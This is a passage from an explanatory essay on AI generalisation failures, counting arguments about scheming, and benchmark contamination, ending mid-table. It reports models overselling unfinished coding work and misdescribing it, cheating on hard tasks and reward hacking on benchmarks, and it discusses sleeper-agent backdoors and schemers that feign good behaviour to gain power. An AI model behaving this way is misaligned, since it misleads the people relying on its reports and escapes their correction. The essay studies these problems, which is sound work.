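*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) provides further evidence that the change is general. The models could to some extent recognise their own harmfulness without first seeing examples of it, and their self-assessment shifted when further training reversed the change. They would not do this if they had only memorised a list of bad programs.

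Emergent misalignment also complicates the slogan that abilities generalise and goals don't, because a bad disposition learned on coding tasks generalised well beyond them. Evans raised the possibility that good behaviour might spread in the same way, which would be very useful if developers could make it happen.

For now, the unintended spread of what a model learns in training is a practical nuisance. A developer may want to train a model on safety research, but *Selective Generalization* warns that documents about reward hacking may teach the model to reward hack, and notes Anthropic's report that training Claude 4 on AI safety data degraded its alignment. In the paper's experiments, gains in ability consistently came with some loss of alignment, and simply mixing examples of good behaviour into the training data was not enough to prevent this.

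### Bad behaviour that training rewarded

Some misbehaviour may occur without a failure of generalisation. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of very difficult task.

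In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it admitted it had not.

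Greenblatt's best guess is that poor incentives in reinforcement learning are the main cause. When a task is hard to grade, a model may get the same reward with less effort by producing work that only looks finished. A reader's comment on the post makes the more general point that training can favor one strategy over another only to the extent that the grader can tell their results apart.

Suppose a model can't complete part of a task. If it honestly reports the missing part, the grader gives it 0.6. If it says nothing, it gets 0.9 when the grader misses the omission and 0 when the grader notices. Saying nothing therefore scores higher on average if the grader notices less than a third of the time. A model that learns to keep quiet in this case has learned what training rewarded, and it will probably do the same on new tasks of that kind.

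In such a case, both gaps in the decomposition could be zero. Training error and error in use could be equally low if the same sort of grader measures both. The fault is in the score, as it was with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. In the spheres experiment, by contrast, the rewards were correct throughout.

Greenblatt's explanation is tentative. It comes mostly from personal experience with tasks unlike typical use, and Greenblatt allows that some bad generalisation may also be involved. Even perfect grading on today's training tasks might not remove the whole problem, if the structure of those tasks still favours appearing to succeed. Greenblatt uses the word "overfitting" to describe people rather than models, suggesting that Anthropic may have overfitted to its own measures of alignment. This would help explain why the company's published assessments sounded so much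 better than Greenblatt's experience.

Other researchers were more positive about the same generation of models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. An AI company employee who replied to Greenblatt stressed that the models generally admitted mistakes when asked, and Greenblatt agreed. These judgements can all be right, since a model may behave well in most conversations and badly on the longest and hardest tasks. Anthropic also said that Opus 4.7, released soon after Greenblatt's post, had improved on many of these behaviours.

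### Models built to fail in a chosen way

Researchers want to use an agent's training to predict how its goals will generalise. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with more than 100 procedures and tests the agents from each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Another approach is to build a model whose failure is known in advance.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) labelled each of 375 multiple-choice science questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" and fine-tuned a small open language model on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B. Bob does the reverse. The trained model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

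The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The reward did not depend on which name the model used, but Alice is the one who answers A questions, and the model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

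The arithmetic is simple. If w is the probability of answering as Alice and s is the accuracy of whichever character is willing to answer, then

accuracy on A = w × s, and accuracy on B = (1 − w) × s.

With s = 0.6 and w = 0.5, both values are 0.3. When w reaches 1, they become 0.6 and 0. Accuracy on A likewise rose from about 0.30 to 0.60 in preliminary tests where the model sampled its answers at random. The starting figure was higher in the main tests because they always took the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters.

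The training changed which of two existing behaviors the model used. It can't have removed knowledge about science, since the questions were identical. This also isn't textbook overfitting, because the researchers measured the results on held-out questions and accuracy on new A questions improved.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised version in which training only changes the weights of fixed policies. If policy i has weight wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ) and earns an average reward of rᵢ, then

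rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the whole mixture).

Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. When two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. Suppose an untrained CoinRun agent runs right with weight 0.3, seeks the coin with weight 0.2, and does nothing useful with weight 0.5. If the first two policies earn 1 and the third earns 0, the average reward is 0.5. The weight on running right then grows at a rate of 0.15 and the weight on seeking the coin at 0.10, although both policies earn the same reward. Training can therefore strengthen an accidental preference even when the reward doesn't favor it.

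In a larger version with six labels, training on any three taught the model to refuse the other three. In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would still find that it underperformed on each new year's tasks.

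The researchers installed these behaviours on purpose, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like them. The results show that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere in this way, but not how often this happens. They are useful in practice for testing detection methods, since the experimenter already knows what those methods should find.

### Whether ability and aim can be separated

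This view assumes that we can tell an inability from a wrong goal, which is not always possible from behaviour alone. An agent that runs past a coin might not have the coin as its goal, or it might have that goal but be unable to recognise the coin anywhere except at the end of a level. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, readers raised a general form of this problem, citing a paper by Armstrong and Mindermann. If you assume that an agent plans perfectly when it actually plans badly, you will infer a goal it doesn't have, because any failure of ability will look like success at some odd goal. One reader asked why, in that case, two dimensions of robustness are better than one.

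*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more concrete reason for doubt. Its agents propose targets and then judge whether they can reach them. That judgement depends partly on ability, because the agent has to understand how it would get there. But an agent that overestimates what it can reach will also choose bad targets. According to the paper, making these judgements more accurate reduced both failures of ability and failures of aim.

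The reply in the discussion was that people can use more evidence than a record of behaviour. They can often tell an incompetent colleague from one with other priorities, and researchers can experiment on a model by changing its prompt or training it a little further. Shah and colleagues use further training in their definition of goal misgeneralisation. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave as if pursuing another one. Under this test, an agent that started collecting coins after a few extra examples was already capable of doing so. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional, and it doesn't specify how much tuning is too much.

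Researchers can also check whether an agent is succeeding at a goal other than the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both the intended goal and a suspected wrong one, never used in training. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests. Since the test levels have at most three chests within reach, a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. An agent whose abilities had not carried over would do badly on both scores. This method works when somebody has already guessed what the wrong goal might be, which is much easier for an agent in this game than for a general-purpose assistant.

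The two kinds of failure probably overlap, and some cases will have no clear answer. The distinction is still useful where a simple experiment can show which kind occurred. For example, making the Alice and Bob model begin its reply as Bob is enough to restore the correct answers to B questions.

### Whether "misgeneralisation" is the right word

Some alignment researchers accept the phenomenon but dislike its name. "Misgeneralisation" suggests that the system grasped the intended goal and then extended it wrongly to new cases. That may be what happens when an AI learns a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but also counts people on opiates as happy. Another AI might never have aimed at happiness, and instead had a mixture of drives that happened to produce the right behaviour in training. Similarly, early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they were not misapplying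 one when they invented contraception.

The critics worry that people will dismiss the whole problem as a lack of intelligence, because they expect a more intelligent AI to know that drugging everyone isn't what we meant by happiness. It probably would know, but knowing what people mean doesn't make a system pursue it. The critics also object that the word implies one natural, correct way to generalise, when the training data permit many.

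Defenders reply that "misgeneralise" describes a system's behaviour and makes no claim about what happens inside it. A programmer who says that software did the wrong thing means that it didn't do what the programmer intended, and "misgeneralise" can be used the same way. "Gets the coin" accurately describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training but not in the new levels. Some critics of the scheming hypothesis doubt that the agent has an inner goal at all, but this description of its behaviour holds either way.

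The narrower definition excludes some cases that people often include. If an AI earns a high reward in a new situation by doing something its designers hate, it has generalised well from the reward they gave it, and the fault is in the reward. If Greenblatt is right about its cause, the overselling of unfinished work is a case of faulty reward, unlike that of the agent that followed the anti-expert.

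## Whether the rarity of overfitting is evidence against scheming AI

A scheming AI behaves well in training so that it can later gain power for its own aims. It would be an extreme case of a capable system with the wrong goal. The main theoretical reason to expect such systems is that a great many goals would lead to scheming. Critics reply that by the same reasoning neural networks should nearly always overfit, and they don't.

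### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins during a training episode. A model might earn high reward because it values the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, whereas a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it cares about the distant future. Whichever it values, it has a reason to collect coins now, so that training leaves its goal unchanged and it can act on that goal later.

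1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't endorse it. The last step depends on training being equally likely to pick any individual model. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food will still eat at a Mexican one. Training might likewise favour one class of model over another.

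Training might favour non-schemers strongly enough to outweigh even a very large number of possible schemer goals. Engineers build working cars, even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal that earns high reward. If each step of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters) halved the remaining possibilities in favour of non-schemers, 100 steps would cancel that advantage. A very large training run may have more than a million steps.

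Carlsmith does endorse the "hazy" argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a further account of why training wouldn't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits this is unprincipled but finds it persuasive anyway. The number of goals still matters in this argument. A model could in principle behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but nobody gives that possibility much weight, because so few goals would lead to it.

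Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25%. It applies to a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than a person, aware of its own situation, and trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered the strict argument with a parody. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, but an overfitted network can do almost anything on new inputs. More possible networks therefore overfit than generalise, so we should expect training to produce an overfitted one. The parody has the same form as the strict argument, but its conclusion is false.

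Their worked case comes from a 2022 paper by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one answer to each problem, so the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

The network trained on 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those still leaves

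19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

functions with perfect training accuracy. A function picked at random from these would have one chance in 19,999 of being right on each new problem, so it would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million right. Belrose and Pope wanted to know what share of the functions would get more than half of the new problems right, but the number was too small for their software. Logarithms give an answer of roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Trained networks nevertheless generalise to new additions.

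The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more functions. In practice they usually do better, so gradient descent is very different from drawing at random from the functions that fit the data.

Belrose and Pope also make the broader claim that training performance predicts test performance very well even when the test data look rather different from the training data, citing work by John Miller and colleagues. A reader objected that this work seems to compare scores on ordinary test data with scores on data from another distribution. If so, it shows that models that do better under familiar conditions tend to do better under unfamiliar ones, which can be true even when the shift gap is large.

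### Networks poisoned on purpose

The networks that memorised random labels showed that a network can learn a function that does badly on new examples. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks on purpose. They changed the training objective to reward a network for fitting the training set and also for doing badly on a separate validation set. The resulting "poisoned" networks had near-perfect training accuracy but got less than 53% right on a third set of examples, used only for testing, where guessing gets 50%. A normally trained network also fitted its training set perfectly, and it got 98.5% of the test examples right.

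The poisoned networks were usually close to the normal one in parameter space, so ordinary training passed near many bad solutions and ended at a good one.

The experiment also shows that gradient descent's tendency to find solutions that generalise is only a default. A modest incentive in the objective was enough to make it find the bad solutions easily. Whether training produces scheming therefore depends a lot on whether anything in training rewards it, and counting possible networks can't settle that.

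### Indifference and inner goals

Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because manufacturers make each face equally likely to land up. But it also implies that dice should often end up balanced on a corner, if it is applied to the angles at which a falling die might come to rest, and that every event has a probability of 50%, if the only two outcomes considered are that it happens or it doesn't. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and Belrose and Pope reject the principle altogether.

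The philosopher Michael Huemer keeps the principle of indifference but applies it only to whatever is most basic in the explanation. This restriction could rescue the argument for scheming. Suppose an AI has a "goal slot" and general machinery that pursues whatever goal the slot contains. Its goal then explains its behaviour, so we could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between functions, and the parody would no longer apply.

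Belrose and Pope therefore also argue against the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal. On their view, a network learns habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is a label people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. A separate slot would be wasteful, because the network would have to retain information useful only for goals it doesn't have. Engineers also generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained parts.

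They also argue that even an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. For example, a hospital planner might use a language model to propose N plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then pick the plan with the lowest estimated risk. With a very large N, the planner would pick plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than blackmail administrators into cancelling all surgery.

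The planner shows that a harder search can fail to produce a schemer, though the result would be about as bad for patients. Its failure is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models. But the planner only scores plans, whereas Carlsmith's estimate concerns systems that reason about how to reach their goals. In a comment on the post, Carlsmith observed that people plainly have such goals. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because they want to be there and know that the flight will get them there. If an AI pursues goals in that way, it hardly matters that its goals are made of habits. Carlsmith agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if "goal" were only a loose summary of behaviour.

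Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that the argument for overfitting fails but thought Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. Training selects parameter settings, and many settings can compute the same function.

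Hubinger illustrated this with a set of points that lie on a line. Many programs implement the same line, because anyone can take the shortest one and add comments or other junk. Mistakenly counting them all as one program makes the line look vastly outnumbered by models that memorise the points, since those models can give any output everywhere else.

Consider all programs 1,000 bits long. Suppose the rule for the line takes 100 bits, and storing the points and looking them up takes 500. The remaining bits can take any value. They do nothing in the line program, but they can determine what the memorising program does away from the points.

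| | Different functions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 2^900 |
| Memorised points | up to 2^500 | 2^500 |

Counting functions gives odds of up to 2^500 to 1 in favour of memorising, but counting programs correctly predicts the line, with odds of 2^400 to 1 in its favour.

Hubinger then applied the same method to scheming. Assume that an aligned model and a schemer need the same knowledge and the same ability to plan, so that only their objectives differ. Let a be the number of bits needed to specify the aligned objective. Let l be the number needed to make an objective long-term, and b the number needed to say which long-term objective it is. With a = 50, l = 20 and b = 40, the aligned objective is simpler than any particular schemer's, at 50 bits against 60. But a schemer can have any long-term objective, so the last 40 bits are free. The shares of all possible bit strings are

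aligned: 2^−50, and schemers: 2^−20.

Schemers outnumber aligned models by 2^30 to 1, or about a billion to 1. This result depends entirely on l being smaller than a. Hubinger believes it is, but acknowledges that others may disagree.

On this account, the rarity of overfitting is a reason to worry more about scheming, because it suggests that training tends to produce short, general rules rather than long lists of answers. "Work towards something in the long term, and do whatever earns reward until then" may be such a rule. Hubinger wrote that he would worry much less about deception if models tended to overfit, although they would also be less capable.

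One of the post's authors replied that giving shorter programs more weight is a substantial assumption, so it shouldn't count as indifference, and that nothing shows neural networks behave like random computer programs. Hubinger agreed that ideally we would count over a network's actual parameters, but said that nobody understands those well enough to do so. This concession matters because counting programs explains why the parody fails, but supports a forecast of scheming only if we know how much of a real network's parameter space corresponds to schemers.

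Hubinger also offered experimental evidence from *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers deliberately gave language models a hidden bad behaviour. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic answered that this tests whether an installed behaviour survives, and provides little evidence about whether training would have produced it. The critic is right with respect to the counting argument, because that argument is about what training produces.

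### Counting and simplicity as one argument

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, regards the counting and simplicity arguments as one argument stated in two ways. In the counting version, "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on make a much longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". In the simplicity version, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever happens to be in memory can fill the blank. The two are equivalent because leaving the goal open both shortens the description and allows more endings. Byrnes concludes that neither version implies that networks should overfit, because a simple rule that generalises also leaves many bits free.

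Byrnes persuaded at least one reviewer of the post, who had called its core point important and underappreciated. The reviewer lowered their score for the post from +9 to +1.

The reviewer still wondered what the counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true chance of heads is within about 3 points of 60%. An estimate can be reliable even when most alternatives are wrong. The reviewer also pointed out that agents learned to go for the coin in CoinRun when it was moved in only a couple of per cent of training levels, although many stranger rules would have fitted those levels too. But the reviewer didn't think this solved the problem, because the simplest rule that fits the training data may not be the one developers want.

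Byrnes replies that the CoinRun agent was far too limited to scheme. Moving the coin worked because an agent that always ran right then lost some reward. A system that understands its training and can plan ahead would go to the coin wherever it was, whatever its long-term goal. Every such goal fits every training example, so adding examples can't rule any of them out. Byrnes adds that if there are other reasons to think a system can't plan in this way, the counting argument provides negligible evidence that it will scheme.

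### Whether overfitting was a reasonable thing to expect

Carlsmith accepts the parallel but denies that it is embarrassing, arguing that someone who knew nothing about how neural networks behave should have given the possibility of overfitting a good deal of weight. They would have been wrong, as people who reason sensibly under uncertainty often are.

Carlsmith returns to Bob, whose city now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. If that is all we know, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess for where Bob ate on Saturday. We then learn that Bob played golf last week, when he could choose from a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options would have led us to guess wrong about his leisure, but we have learned almost nothing about his taste in food. We would learn more about that if we heard that Bob had gone out of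 his way to find a Mexican restaurant in another city full of Chinese ones.

To argue from the rarity of overfitting that scheming is unlikely, critics therefore need to name a property that training favours and that networks which generalise have but schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but a schemer may also be simple. Another candidate is behaving the same way on training and test data, but a schemer pursues the same goal on both.

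Carlsmith also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems right to give each person about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to make everyone equally likely. Belrose and Pope reject the principle, which leaves that judgement unexplained. They have a stronger case against treating equal probabilities as a safe default for a complicated process such as training, where many causes lie between the starting point and the result.

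Another commenter suggested that networks rarely overfit today because researchers worked hard to prevent it. Early attempts at training probably went wrong in many ways, and anyone who didn't yet know the remedies should have expected overfitting. By this reasoning, we are in a similar position with scheming, because we don't yet know how to prevent it. The networks in Zhang's experiment generalised fairly well even without the usual regularisers. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because researchers had already selected network designs and training settings that worked.

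Developers also have a lot of influence over how networks generalise. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that "generalize the way humans want". A reader called this misleading. When a network generalises badly, developers look at what it got wrong, guess what was missing from the data, add it and train again. Eventually the network does what they want, and people attribute the result to its inductive bias. Developers can only correct failures they can see, and a schemer would show them none until it acted.

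### Bertrand's paradox

In May 2026, an essay written at a seminar on superintelligence returned to the indifference dispute, using a nineteenth-century puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. Bertrand asked how likely a randomly chosen chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

| How to choose the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circumference | 1/3 |
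| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method gives equal weight to all its options, yet each produces a different answer, so "a random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. The essay argues that "a random goal" is undefined in the same way. Sorting minds by their goals distorts their relative proportions, much as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The essay concludes that neither optimists nor pessimists should be confident about what future AI systems will want.

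A commenter objected that this only moves the problem to the choice of how to divide up the possible minds, since minds that care about human happiness have a tiny share in almost all of the many divisions. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and replied with an example from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. But evolution produces legs readily, and we don't yet know how hard it is to set up a training process that just as readily produces AI systems that don't kill us.

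The commenter also doubted that anyone can avoid assigning probabilities. They argued that nearly everyone would take a bet that paid a billion dollars if humanity survived superintelligent AI and cost one cent otherwise, which implies some view of the odds. The author partly agreed and conceded that counting arguments provide some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker the more the count differs from how developers train these systems. That seems a better position than claiming they provide none.

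Bertrand's puzzle is also less troublesome for neural networks than for chords. Developers specify how they choose a network, by drawing its starting parameters from a known distribution and then applying gradient descent. How often this produces a schemer therefore has a definite answer, even if nobody can work it out. The experiment Wilson cites, in which a network with randomly drawn parameters generalised without gradient descent, comes close to answering the corresponding question for overfitting. The same method wouldn't work for scheming, because random draws would essentially never produce a network capable of it.

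### Goals that earn the same test scores

How much should a good test score change our minds? By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under one hypothesis ÷ chance under the other).

We can test whether the addition network has overfitted by giving it new sums. A network that generalises might get each sum right 99% of the time, while one that answers arbitrarily would get it right once in 19,999 tries. Three correct answers in a row would multiply the odds that the network generalises by (0.99 × 19,999)³, or nearly 8 trillion.

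If schemers and honest models are equally likely to do well on held-out examples, the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who starts with a 25% probability that a capable model is a schemer should still be at 25% after a million correct answers. The rarity of overfitting means only that the generalisation gap (the difference between performance on training and held-out examples) is usually small, and a schemer's gap could be zero.

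The rarity of overfitting bears on scheming indirectly. It shows that the number of functions with some property is a very poor guide to what training produces, which defeats the strict counting argument when applied to functions. But losing one reason to expect schemers doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, which would require evidence that training actively disfavours them.

Belrose and Pope sketch some reasons to doubt that training would produce a schemer. Deep networks behave in some ways like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed subtle signs that it could escape.

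Carlsmith also thinks the extra reasoning counts against schemers, and estimates how much computation it takes. If a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and deciding to play along with training takes ten, that decision uses 0.1% of the available steps. Training can give a schemer a simpler goal, which by a generous estimate saves 0.0001% of the network's parameters. In percentage terms, the extra reasoning uses a thousand times what the simpler goal saves, not counting the computation needed to watch for a chance to escape.

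Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation and doubts that it applies to models with some form of memory. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 1,000 tokens at 10,000 steps per token takes 10 million steps. If it needs to decide only once, the share of steps spent deciding falls to 0.0001%, which only equals the saving. But if the model decides to scheme in its written reasoning, its developers can read the decision.

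## How much benchmark scores owe to exposure to the test

A test score is good evidence of how a model will perform on new examples only if developers kept the test out of training. This is hard to guarantee with public benchmarks, because anyone can read the questions, copy them, or build practice tasks that resemble them. One check is to write a new version of the benchmark and give it to the same models. Scores usually fall, but exposure to the original test is only one possible reason.

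### Why scores fall on a fresh version

| Cause | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Contamination: the training data contain the benchmark's own items or answers | Raises the score on those items |
| Benchmark-targeted training | Raises the score on the original and on close imitations of it |
| A fresh version that is harder, or tests something else | Lowers the score on the fresh version |
| Faulty grading | Can raise or lower either score |

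Only the first two involve fitting a model to the test. To separate them from a change in difficulty, researchers need a comparison that had no chance of exposure, such as people, or a model that finished training before the benchmark appeared. Then

excess drop = (old score − new score, for the model) − (old score − new score, for the comparison).

Suppose a model's score falls from 80% on the original test to 65% on a new one, while people's scores fall from 90% to 80%. Harder questions account for about 10 points of the model's 15-point drop, and exposure to the original test might account for the other 5. This estimate assumes that the harder questions lower the model's score as much as people's, which is often doubtful.

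### Image, Kaggle and arithmetic tests up to 2024

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing image networks fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet ones.

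The networks ranked in almost the same order on the old and new pictures, and each point gained on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. If researchers' years of competing on the same test pictures had caused the drop, the newest networks should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones, because their designers had the most test scores to learn from.

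Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they chose the pictures whose labels annotators agreed on most, the networks scored about 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet test. In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched new pictures to old ones. About 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so any effect of overfitting to the test was small.

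Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers usually draw the public and private test sets from the same data, so neither should be harder. A consistent drop from public to private scores would therefore mean entrants had adapted to the public set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) found little sign of such a drop.

Language models brought a different problem, since their training text may include the test itself. GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. In several model families, scores fell at almost every model size, while those of the leading models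 of the time hardly changed. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's wording tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

These studies make exposure look like a minor problem for good models. But they predate the growth of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in 2025, which gave developers both a way and a reason to train models towards particular tests.

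### Faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks

OpenAI meant SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes, to be a clean test. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. The model sees a bug report and the unfixed code, but not the tests that check its changes. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

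The auditors examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a model without it can score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

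On one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the bug report didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django, a popular web framework, had introduced it. The model may have learned this from Django's public release notes without ever seeing the benchmark. A programmer who knew Django well might have had the same advantage, so it is not always clear what counts as contamination.

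OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code, and GPT-5.2 recalled an exact fix from a short hint. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed some, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. The published examples are good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks. They don't show how many, or how much this raised the models' scores.

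OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited that benchmark, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A researcher working with AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a team of software engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

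If models always failed broken tasks, no model could score much above 70%. Models have reached 80.3%, so they must have passed many broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Models can also pass by looking up the answer. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that one model did this in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro.

Broken tasks still can't explain most of the rise. Even if the engineers' higher count is right and the best model passed every broken task, those tasks would give it 34.1 points. The other 46.2 would have to come from sound tasks, and that is about twice what the earlier model scored on the whole benchmark. Contamination could have inflated the score on sound tasks too, but when OpenAI ran its earlier probe on SWE-Bench Pro, contamination was much rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix.

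Weak tests also help to explain Sutskever's puzzle of high scores and modest usefulness. METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers to review AI solutions to 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, the maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that the automatic grader had accepted, many of them for basic functional errors. This can happen without overfitting, because maintainers check for more than the tests cover. METR still regards benchmarks as useful but not decisive evidence of what AI can do in practice.

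### Base models that recite the test

The most detailed measurements of contamination come from Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They tested four base models (language models that have been pretrained but not trained further) on 20 public benchmarks.

Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples followed by a test question. The model continues the text, and the software cuts it off after the answer. Qin and colleagues instead let each model keep writing until it reached a length limit. A base model will normally go on to produce more questions in the same format, but some of these models wrote out real questions from the rest of the test that were not in the input.

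Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, answered problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with the benchmark's own solution. It also reproduced the typo "for examble" in problem 67. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and common sense, one output continued with 15 more questions, 14 of which completely matched real test items.

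Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the whole question, the reference answer, and either all the answer options or the accompanying passage in one place. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For the programming benchmarks, the model had to reproduce the reference program, so a different program that worked didn't count.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
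|---|---|---|---|---|
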